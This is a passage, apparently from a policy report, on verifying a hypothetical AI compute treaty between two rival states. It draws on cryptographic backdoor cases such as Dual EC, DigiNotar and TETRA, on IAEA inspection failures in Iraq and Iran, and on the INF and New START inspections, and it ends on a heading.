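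Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew. They set up three types of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its own recorded traffic. They also note that researchers could detect the Debian flaw from the keys alone, whereas nobody without *d* could distinguish the numbers produced by the altered ScreenOS from those of earlier versions. No key test that A could run from its own offices would have caught this change.

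No government has publicly confirmed who was behind the Juniper tampering. Bloomberg attributed it to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. If Bloomberg's account is right, a US agency promoted a weakness that a rival then took over in equipment used by the US government. State A should therefore hesitate before putting a backdoor into equipment that State B will hold, because B might find the backdoor and alter it so that B can use it and A can't.

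### The trust infrastructure: DigiNotar and Flame

When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate. Browsers trust many of these authorities, and in 2011 nearly any of them could issue a certificate that browsers would accept for nearly any website.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder took over the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority whose customers included the Dutch government, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules, but the intruder controlled the computers that sent instructions to the modules, so he or she did not need to extract a key. The security company Fox-IT found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google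 certificate. Someone could have read those users' email while their browsers showed a secure connection. Many people suspected the Iranian government because of where the victims were, but nobody has proved that it was responsible.

The makers of Flame, the espionage program mentioned earlier, forged a certificate without breaking into the certificate authority. Microsoft ran a licensing service that still signed certificates using the weak hash function MD5. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one harmless and one that let them sign software as Microsoft. The service signed the harmless one, and its signature was also valid for the other. Flame could then pose as a Windows update on nearby computers. The Washington Post reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Flame.

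Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, studied the forged certificate and concluded that its makers had used an unpublished version of the MD5 attack. They had evidently done their own mathematical research, although academics had already shown that this kind of forgery was possible.

### Keys that are shorter than they look

A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A designer can advertise a long key but weaken the cipher by using the key in a way that allows far fewer possibilities.

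| Cipher | Advertised key | Effective key | Time to try all effective keys at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1, for early mobile internet | 64 bits | 40 bits | 18 minutes, instead of 585 years |
| TEA1, for TETRA radios | 80 bits | 32 bits | 4 seconds, instead of 38 million years |

In 2021 Christof Beierle, Patrick Derbez and colleagues showed that two of the three parts of the GEA-1 cipher had only 2<sup>40</sup> possible combinations of starting states. They tried a million random designs of the same type, and none was nearly as weak. The European standards body ETSI acknowledged that export rules had limited the cipher's strength.

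TETRA is a radio system used by police forces, armies and power grid operators. In 2023 the Dutch company Midnight Blue published its analysis of TEA1, a TETRA encryption algorithm it had obtained by taking apart a radio's software. ETSI denied that TEA1's short key was a backdoor and again pointed to export rules. The denial doesn't help users much, since few knew how weak their encryption was. Unlike Dual EC, TEA1 had no secret number to keep others out, so anyone who discovered the weakness could exploit it.

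In 2025 Midnight Blue reported a similar weakness in an optional extra layer of encryption for TETRA. One version used a 128-bit cipher but reduced the key to 56 bits. A thousand computers, each testing a billion keys a second, could try every possible key in less than a day.

### Recent attacks by states

Attacks disclosed in 2025 and 2026 mostly targeted the software around the cryptography. In March 2025 the security company Mandiant reported that a group linked to China had put backdoors on Juniper routers. The routers ran only files with an approved signature, so the attackers inserted their code into a program that was already running.

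In September 2025 Cisco disclosed that attackers, whom it had earlier described as state-sponsored, had altered the start-up software of some of its firewalls so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. Cisco saw these alterations only on older models that did not check signatures when they started.

In February 2026, the developer of Notepad++, a popular text editor, announced that attackers had diverted some users' update requests to malicious servers. Researchers thought a Chinese state group was probably responsible. Older versions of the updater did not properly verify what they downloaded. In both the Cisco and Notepad++ cases, a signature check might have stopped the attackers, but the products either lacked one or applied it badly.

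### What the agencies could not break

These cases suggest that even the richest intelligence agencies often cannot break good cryptography directly. The CIA would have had little need to buy Crypto AG if it could read any cipher. In 2014, Der Spiegel published documents leaked by Snowden that include records of messages the NSA could not decrypt. The senders had used PGP and OTR, two freely available encryption systems.

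The Intercept (2015) published a 2011 document about British and American capabilities against Juniper's devices. Bloomberg reports that the British agency GCHQ had developed secret ways into at least 13 NetScreen models. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told The Intercept that these capabilities appeared unconnected to the weaknesses Juniper later announced, so GCHQ had apparently found ways in that did not depend on the altered *Q*.

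This evidence supports using well-studied public algorithms with full-length keys. It is less reassuring about the rest of the system, most of which B would control in its own data centre.

The evidence also cannot rule out a secret mathematical advance. The leaked documents are more than a decade old, and an agency would probably tell very few people about its best methods. Flame's makers had an unpublished attack on MD5. In the 1970s, IBM's designers knew of a method for attacking ciphers that academics did not publish until around 1990, and they kept it secret at the NSA's request.

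A state can also afford calculations too expensive for others. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could break key exchanges that relied on one widely shared 1,024-bit number, and so read connections to two thirds of VPN servers. The remedy was to use larger numbers. A system meant to withstand states should similarly use generous key sizes and allow its algorithms to be replaced quickly.

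### Equipment that both rivals can trust

A wants to know that a monitoring device reports the truth, and B wants to know that it reveals nothing else, so each needs protection against tampering by the other. Four procedures can help, but each blocks only some of the ways to tamper.

| Procedure | Supplier | Standard | Product | Trust infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly generated parameters | No | Yes, for constants such as *Q* | No | No |
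| Open designs | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Random selection between inspection and use | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Separate builds by each side | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |

To generate a parameter jointly, A and B each choose a random number and publish its hash. They then reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes, and combine them. They use an agreed public method to turn the result into a point on the curve. Neither side can steer the outcome, and neither learns a *d*.

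*How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses how hard it would be for an attacker to find a curve that meets the public's criteria but has a weakness only the attacker knows about. If one curve in a million had such a weakness, B could try about a million starting numbers and present one that produced a weak curve. The joint method gives B only one attempt, because B must commit to its number before seeing A's. B could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing A's, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a breach rather than allow another try.

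Crypto AG's machines, GEA-1 and TEA1 all relied on secret algorithms, and open designs would have made tampering with them much harder. But Dual EC was public, and NIST still took years to withdraw it after experts warned against it. Each side therefore needs the right to reject a component it does not understand, without having to prove that it has a backdoor.

Random selection deals with the problem that an inspector who takes a device apart could also alter it. Suppose B supplies 40 identical devices. A picks 20 at random to dismantle at home, and the other 20 go into use. If B tampered with 4 of the 40, the chance that A takes at least one of them is

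$$1-\frac{20\times 19\times 18\times 17}{40\times 39\times 38\times 37}\approx 0.95.$$

If B tampered with only one device, the chance falls to 50 percent. Both sides must also guard the remaining devices until installation. Comparing devices cannot reveal a flaw in the standard, because every device would have the same flaw.

A's laboratory is more likely to recognise tampering if the hardware is simple. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a radiation detector for checking nuclear warheads, built around the 6502, a processor from 1975. Nobody in 1975 could have planned a backdoor for this use, and the chip's parts are large enough to examine under a microscope. The 6502 is far too slow to monitor an AI chip directly, but it could do a small job such as comparing two hashes.

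A and B each turn the agreed source code into a working program on their own computers. If they use the same build instructions and get the same hash, they can be fairly confident that neither build system added anything. This would have caught the change to ScreenOS if the intruder made it only on the server that prepared new versions, as Bloomberg's account suggests. If the intruder had altered the source, both builds would have contained the new *Q*. Each side should therefore keep its own copy of the approved source and examine every change.

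Hardware is harder to compare, so each side could build its own device. A's device would take measurements and sign them. B's device would sit between A's device and the outside world and let through only messages in an agreed format. The format must leave no room for hidden data, and A would need to check that B's device passed on every message unchanged.

Separate builds would expose a forged update like Flame's, because its hash would not match the one both sides had calculated, but they would not stop someone from using a false certificate to divert A's connection. To prevent this, A and B could exchange public keys in person and program their equipment to accept only those keys, with no outside certificate authority. They could also require both governments to sign every update, so that an intruder who took over only one side's signing system could not install anything.

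## Finding where an inspection regime can be deceived

Even a monitoring device that both sides trust covers only the room where it is installed. Inspectors are similarly limited to the places they visit, and Iraq exploited this throughout the 1980s. The IAEA sent inspectors to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre outside Baghdad twice a year, and they found nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists in other buildings on the site were learning how to make material for a bomb.

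Iraq had promised not to do this when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have given up nuclear weapons. Few states suspected of cheating ever have to open their files, but after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors access to Iraqi sites, staff and documents. Historians can therefore compare what the earlier inspectors saw with what was happening around them.

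### The accounts behind the inspections

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a chemical process separates it from the rest. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a bomb-maker has to enrich the uranium, usually to about 90 percent uranium-235.

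Iraq's agreement followed a standard model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state divides its plants into areas and records all nuclear material that enters or leaves each one. Inspectors count fuel elements, take their own measurements and compare the results with the records. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras.

IAEA safeguards aim for the "timely detection" of a missing significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a bomb after manufacturing losses. The agency sets this amount at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the material into a weapon.

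The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, that both values are about eight times too high. An experienced weapons laboratory could certainly build a bomb with less material, but Iraq probably could not. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, thought Iraq would have struggled to make two bombs from 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium because its methods wasted so much.

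The model agreement also has deliberate gaps. Safeguards do not cover uranium in mines and ore processing. A state may withdraw material for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine reactors, and the IAEA has no right to classified details of that use. States can reject individual inspectors, and the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs.

### How much a measurement error can hide

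Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to do. Inspectors add the year's receipts to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. The remainder is the "material unaccounted for". It should be zero, but plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments make errors. If the measurements are accurate to 1 percent, the uncertainty is

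$$8{,}000\ \text{kg}\times 0.01=80\ \text{kg}=10\ \text{significant quantities}.$$

If the 80 kg is a standard deviation (the typical size of an error) and the inspectors accept one false alarm in 20 years, they would raise the alarm only when about 132 kg seemed to be missing. If the operator stole 8 kg, the chance of an alarm that year would rise from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

Checking the accounts every month helps less than one might expect, because although each month's uncertainty falls to 6.7 kg, the thief now has to take only 0.7 kg a month. If the errors are random, they partly cancel over the year and leave an uncertainty of about 23 kg, still almost three significant quantities. If one instrument always reads 1 percent low, its errors do not cancel. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras, seals and a constant presence at large plants of this kind.

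State A would find it easier to check a single data centre. B's hall can do almost thirteen times the permitted amount of computation in a year, so a 1 percent error in measuring its total output would hide only about an eighth of a forbidden run. But if B had 100 such halls and A checked only the national total, the same 1 percent error would hide about a dozen forbidden runs.

### Two days at Tuwaitha

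Inspectors in Iraq could count the fuel elements one by one, so measurement was not the difficulty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* describes a typical visit before the war. A single inspector arrived on a date announced long in advance. Iraq usually refused visas to anyone without a Soviet or East European passport. An Iraqi official accompanied the inspector everywhere, including to meals. Within two days, the inspector had checked the reactors, the fuel and a storage shed and gone home.

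The areas visited at Tuwaitha took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) by Thorne, who led one of the inspections after the war. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high protected the site from air attack and blocked the view. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first postwar team, recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that inspectors did not know what was happening behind the banks. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi scientist who defected, said that escorts followed routes that avoided the secret buildings and that staff rehearsed their answers for days. The Middle East Policy Council, which published his account, adds that an Iraqi physicist had worked as an IAEA inspector, so Iraq knew the agency's procedures.

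Iraq had turned to enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. According to Albright, it tried at least five methods at a cost of more than $1 billion. The most advanced was electromagnetic separation, which sends uranium through a magnetic field where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and later published much of the technology, and no export control list covered the main equipment. Iraq did the research at Tuwaitha, put a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a copy at Ash Sharqat. It also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that, according to Thorne, it had never told the IAEA about.

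The programme had problems of its own, and Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It would not have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium before 1992. The inspectors had missed roughly a decade of work, but the programme had not yet produced a supply of bomb material.

Iraq also broke the rules inside a reactor that inspectors did visit. Its scientists secretly irradiated home-made fuel there and separated 2.7 grams of plutonium from it. Together with an earlier batch, from fuel the IAEA had exempted, this came to about 5 grams. According to the Los Angeles Times, inspectors had instructions to worry only about amounts above 8 kg, 1,600 times as much. Five grams is too little for a bomb, but producing it was good practice for making one. A treaty that checks only for training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations would similarly miss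 the small runs B uses to work out how to do a large one.

### The visit of November 1990

Shortly after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within six months, using the highly enriched reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors came that November, and on the 27th the IAEA announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1990).

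The announcement was correct because Iraq had not yet taken anything. According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert the fuel after this inspection. Albright's figures for the fuel's weight and enrichment give the following amounts.

| Condition of the fuel | Fuel elements | Uranium-235 before any use in a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | 69 | 11.3 kg |
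| Lightly used | 38 | 11.0 kg |
| Heavily used | 68 | 10.8 kg |
| Total | 175 | About 33 kg |

No single group reached the 25 kg threshold for a significant quantity, but the total did. The unused fuel, which was the easiest to work with, contained less than half that amount.

Iraq planned to process one fuel element a day, starting with the easiest. Its extraction plant was ready just before the allied bombing began on 17 January 1991. If Iraq had started processing that day, it would have finished the unused and lightly used fuel, which contained about 22 kg of uranium-235, in early May, at about the time the next routine inspection would have been due.

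Inspectors might then have noticed that the fuel was gone. Several people who later studied the programme thought Iraq could have finished a bomb by mid-1991 at the earliest, and more probably by the end of the year, so routine inspections might have given some warning. But that would have depended on Iraq letting the inspectors in and on its engineers being slow. Visits six months apart could not guarantee timely detection, given the one to three months the IAEA allows for spent fuel.

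Hymans (2014) writes that the crash programme had barely got past the planning stage. That seems too generous to the inspectors. Iraq had tested the extraction plant without radioactive material and had cut the ends off one fuel element, although the bomb design still had serious problems. Bombing stopped the work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after the general in charge of it, Hussein Kamel, defected. Hymans notes that just before the war the agency had called Iraq's respect for its safeguards "exemplary".

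### Why nobody asked about the other buildings

Inspectors made routine inspections at agreed points and could not enter other buildings at will. According to Findlay's *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (2021), the IAEA also barred its staff from officially using press reports or intelligence from governments. Thorne told the Los Angeles Times that if he had hinted at receiving such intelligence, "my neck would have been wrung".

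The IAEA nevertheless had the right to ask for more, since its agreements covered undeclared material too. While states were negotiating the model agreement, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. The other states rejected the idea because a state could then cheat by leaving material out of its declaration, according to Findlay (2022) in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit. If a state's information was inadequate, the agency could request a special inspection, including at places the state had not declared. The IAEA's Board of Governors reaffirmed this right in February 1992 (Hansard, 1992). According to a later answer in Hansard (1992), special inspections have no fixed notice period, but the IAEA must consult the state first.

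In practice, the IAEA carried out about half a dozen special inspections in twenty years, all to recheck fuel it already knew about. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the safeguards department, recalled that the talks in 1970 left "a sort of dogma for field work" that ruled out looking for secret activities. When the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined in 1985, she was surprised that some colleagues in the legal office believed safeguards concerned only declared material. Findlay suggests that the belief lasted because engineers were more comfortable with things they could measure, budgets were tight, and nobody had yet caught a state in a major violation. The last reason is circular, since inspectors who look only at declared material are unlikely to find the violations that would change their minds.

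The United States had a study that could have corrected the mistake but kept it secret. After the Osirak bombing, Americans who had worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. Their statements prompted the study, which used the negotiating records to establish what the drafters had intended. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) reports that the study was complete in 1984 but that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency released it only in 1996. Earlier publication might have changed nothing, since the agreement's wording was already public, but it would have given a doubtful inspector something to cite.

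Hans Blix, who ran the IAEA at the time, did not accept that the system had failed. He pointed out that American intelligence had missed the programme too, and that inspectors need to know which building or city to search. This is a fair defence for Tarmiya, since the United States had far better national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection) than the IAEA. It is weaker for Tuwaitha, where the inspectors were already on the site and needed no tip to ask what the other three quarters were for. Baute (2004), who then headed the IAEA's Iraq office, concedes in *Timeline Iraq* that with wider authority the inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings.

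Asking might still have achieved little. Iraq could have refused, and the IAEA would have gone to its board with no evidence except the refusal. David Kay, who led some of the postwar inspections, warned that tips are often wrong, and that a clever state could plant false ones until the inspectors had embarrassed themselves several times and became reluctant to try again. A Verifier with the right to go anywhere therefore has to plan for searches that find nothing, and its governments have to treat them as normal.

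### Failures with other causes

Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz began as another undeclared site. Iran's safeguards agreement had been in force since May 1974, as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) shows. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building the plant. Under the reporting rule Iran then followed, it had to give the IAEA a new plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build for years without declaring anything. A treaty on AI would leave the same gap if B had to declare a data centre only when the first large run was about to start. Iran had broken other rules, for example by testing centrifuges with uranium it had not reported. A second hidden enrichment plant, at a military base near Qom, became public in 2009. The IAEA described it that November in a report that New Paradigms Forum's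 *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* discusses.

Syria hid a nuclear reactor supplied by North Korea by building it partly underground and disguising it from satellites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Is the Facility at Qusayr, Syria an Underground Nuclear Facility*. Israel destroyed it in 2007, and Syria denied that it had been a reactor. By the time of the IAEA's only visit to the bombed site, Syria had cleared away the ruins, but a river pumping station remained. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* notes that the agency found the station's electricity supply adequate to cool a 25-megawatt reactor. A large data centre also needs a lot of cooling and power, which are hard to disguise completely.

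In North Korea the accounting worked well and the inspectors did find the discrepancy, but the agreement failed when they asked for access. The country told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once. Some plutonium slowly turns into another element, americium, and chemical separation removes any that has built up, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The IAEA's samples pointed to several separations over a few years, which meant North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected waste from the separations was kept. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get into the two sites.

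Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then helped to destroy. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent the following decade asking about gaps and contradictions in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Destroying everything on the list was an achievement, but it could not show that the list was complete. State A would face the same problem on the first day of a treaty if B wrote the initial register of chips.

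The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate, so the Soviet Union had no inspectors to deceive. The Soviet government signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to visit and check. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

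### Iran since June 2025

*Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes* (Albright and Faragasso, 2025) describes the attacks by Israel and the United States on Iran's main nuclear sites, including Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, in June 2025. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the attacks began. That would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

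In early July 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to some undamaged facilities. In November the IAEA reported that it had been unable to check the enriched uranium for five months and had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material was.

Inspectors in Iran knew the amount of missing material almost to the kilogram but not where it was, whereas in Iraq they had not known what they were missing. The bombing also makes any later count harder to interpret. If inspectors eventually found 400 kg, the missing 41 kg could be dust under a collapsed tunnel, or Iran could have hidden it. That 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity.

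The Institute for Science and International Security reported in *Imagery Shows Sanitization Effort at the Attacked Mojdeh Site* (2025) that Iran had also razed a bombed physics institute in northern Tehran by 19 August 2025. It thought the clean-up would probably remove evidence of weapons work (Landay, 2025). Satellite pictures cannot establish the motive, since Iran might also have bulldozed the ruins because they were dangerous. But Iran has emptied a suspect site before. In 2018 it removed the contents of a warehouse in the Turquz-Abad district of Tehran before the IAEA had inspected it, a delay the Institute complained about in *Revealed*. According to *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019), the IAEA later found uranium particles at a site it did not name, which Iranian officials identified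 as the warehouse. Uranium leaves traces that survive a hurried removal, but a computation leaves much less behind, and B could wipe or destroy the disks. A late inspection would therefore probably harm A more than it harmed the IAEA.

### A checklist for finding the blind spot

Before relying on inspections, A could go through the draft treaty with these questions.

- What does B have to declare, and when? A should look for exemptions, such as one for military computing, and for anything B can build before its duty to report begins.
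- How would A know that the first declaration is complete? Chip makers' sales records would be one source that B does not write.
- What share of each site can inspectors enter? If the answer is a quarter, A should ask what B does in the rest.
- Who chooses the sites, the inspectors and the route through the building?
- How much notice does B get, and how long would it need to move or erase the evidence?
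- Is the longest gap between visits shorter than the violation? For B's hall, the violation takes 29 days.
- How large a violation would fit inside the measurement error, or inside many small runs that each stay below the reporting threshold?
- May inspectors act on satellite pictures, press reports and tips from governments? Someone also has to judge whether a tip is a plant.
- What happens if B refuses? The treaty should set a deadline and state in advance that an unexplained refusal counts as a violation, because by then A may have no other evidence.
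- When did inspectors last use their strongest right? The IAEA's right to special inspections had almost lapsed through disuse. A could insist on a few searches of undeclared places every year, chosen at random, so that a request does not amount to an accusation.

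## Identifying what made inspection regimes hold

Inspections have also worked between governments that expected each other to cheat. From 1988, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one, while each country still aimed thousands of warheads at the other. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed more than 50 years of nuclear verification and found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type, although weaker predecessors did have them. State A needs to know which features made the difference, because an agreement on AI could copy only some of them.

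### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, and the United States 846 missiles and 289 launchers, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). Inspectors from each country watched the other's crews destroy the missiles and launchers.

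Inspectors under the INF Treaty began by checking what each side had declared. The Americans carried out 115 inspections in the first 90 days, covering 133 sites in the Soviet Union and allied countries. By May 2001, when the right to inspect ended, the United States had made 540 inspections and the other parties 311. These figures come from the American envoy's speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

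Destroying old missiles doesn't stop a factory from making new ones. The Votkinsk plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage and a canister of similar size and weight. So the Soviet Union could have shipped an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the two sides dealt with this. Up to 30 American inspectors could watch the plant's exits and perimeter day and night, but they could not go inside. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan the missile in its canister. They were looking for a 20-centimetre difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile at random and look inside its open canister. Soviet inspectors had similar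 rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The arrangement survived a serious dispute in March 1990, when Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to use their X-ray scanner and moved three missiles out of Votkinsk without a scan. The Americans had the first canister opened instead, and the US secretary of state protested. Experts from both countries then met at the plant for five days and agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month. The inspectors could check the cargo without the scanner, and the governments had an established way to settle the dispute.

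### Declare first, choose afterwards

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended inspections to long-range weapons in the 1990s. Its successor, New START, came into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments gave every missile and bomber an identification number, exchanged data twice a year, and notified each other when weapons moved. By February 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

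The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains how American inspectors checked Russia's warhead counts. At a missile base, Russia had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Russia had to commit to its numbers before it knew which missile they would choose, just as a prover in a zero-knowledge proof commits to its data before receiving the random challenge.

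The Americans could do this up to ten times a year. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, ten random choices would catch at least one of them with probability

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance of detection would be about 10 percent. This inspection method was therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but poor at finding a few extra warheads, which would have made little military difference.

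As late as 2020, the US government found Russia in full compliance with the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both sides stopped inspections that March because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own data.

For 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this assessment rested on national technical means. Satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large violation, but the United States needed inspectors and declarations to determine whether a small one had occurred.

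New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's limits informally for another year. The offer included no verification. Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did. On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits.

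Some critics see a longer pattern of Russian cheating. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) has collected articles from 2014 to 2026 on Russian noncompliance with both the INF Treaty and New START. Russia clearly broke New START's rules on inspections and data, but the State Department's findings do not show a large breach of its limits. Good inspections also did not save the treaty. Russia said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, a demand inspectors had no power to address.

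### What random visits can find

Inspectors can rarely go everywhere, so they take a sample. Suppose a list contains *N* sites, *d* of them hide a violation, and inspectors visit *n* sites at random. The number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N* is written C(*N*, *n*), and C(*N* − *d*, *n*) of those choices miss every violation. The chance of visiting at least one guilty site is therefore

$$1-\frac{C(N-d,\,n)}{C(N,\,n)}.$$

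With 20 sites, 2 in violation and 5 visits, this gives

$$1-\frac{C(18,5)}{C(20,5)}=1-\frac{8568}{15504}\approx 0.45.$$

Inspectors would miss both guilty sites more often than not. If they draw 5 from all 20 sites in each new round, and the violations continue, the chance of finding at least one guilty site rises to about 69 percent after two rounds, 83 percent after three and 91 percent after four.

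Inspectors who draw from the full list of sites every round may visit the same site twice, but B has no safe site because any of them could be drawn next. If inspectors crossed off each site after a visit, they would cover the whole list in four rounds, but B could move its forbidden work to a site they had just cleared and keep it there safely until they started the list again.

If inspectors recognise a violation only half the time, the chance in a single round falls from 45 to 24 percent.

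The formula helps to check a claim about New START. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year at 35 Russian sites, whereas START I had allowed 28 at 70. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen as saying that this meant almost twice as many inspections per facility. That is true only if the ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons count double, because each collected information that had previously required two visits. If one site were in violation and every visit went to a different site, the chance of inspecting it in a given year would be 51 percent (18/35), a useful improvement on the 40 percent (28/70) under START I but much less than double.

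The formula covers only the sites on the list. If B has a 21st data centre that A doesn't know about, inspectors could visit the other 20 every day and still not find it. Inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared plants before 1991 for the same reason. A has to find unlisted sites by other means, such as satellites, suppliers' records or informants.

### Destroying declared weapons

Inspectors have an easier job when a state presents its weapons for destruction. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors checked the weapons and stayed at the plants while crews burned or neutralised them. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both many years late. The OPCW then announced that the members had destroyed everything they had declared.

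Neither country had much reason to cheat on this part of the agreement. Much of the stock was old and dangerous to keep, and the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American weapons in 1985. The declared totals are also poor evidence of whether small amounts were kept elsewhere. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed the Russian government, which denied it. Russia had never declared any Novichok. The convention lets members demand a short-notice search of any site in another member state, but none did so in its first 25 years.

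South Africa built six usable nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and inspectors arrived. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. Officials had shredded the design documents, so the IAEA used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapon-grade uranium the plant had made, and compared this with what remained. South Africa let inspectors go where they asked and interview staff. Inspectors also watched workers fill in the shafts dug for a nuclear test. The IAEA found no sign that South Africa's declaration was incomplete.

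*Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* compares South Africa with Iraq, Libya and North Korea, and concludes that the inspectors' success depended mostly on the inspected state's willingness to cooperate and was never limited by technical capability. South Africa and Libya wanted to show that they had ended their weapons programs, so the work went fairly quickly. In Iraq and North Korea it dragged on or remained unfinished. This is discouraging for A, which wants a mechanism that works when B is unwilling, so Iraq deserves a closer look.

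### Iraq from 1991 to 1998

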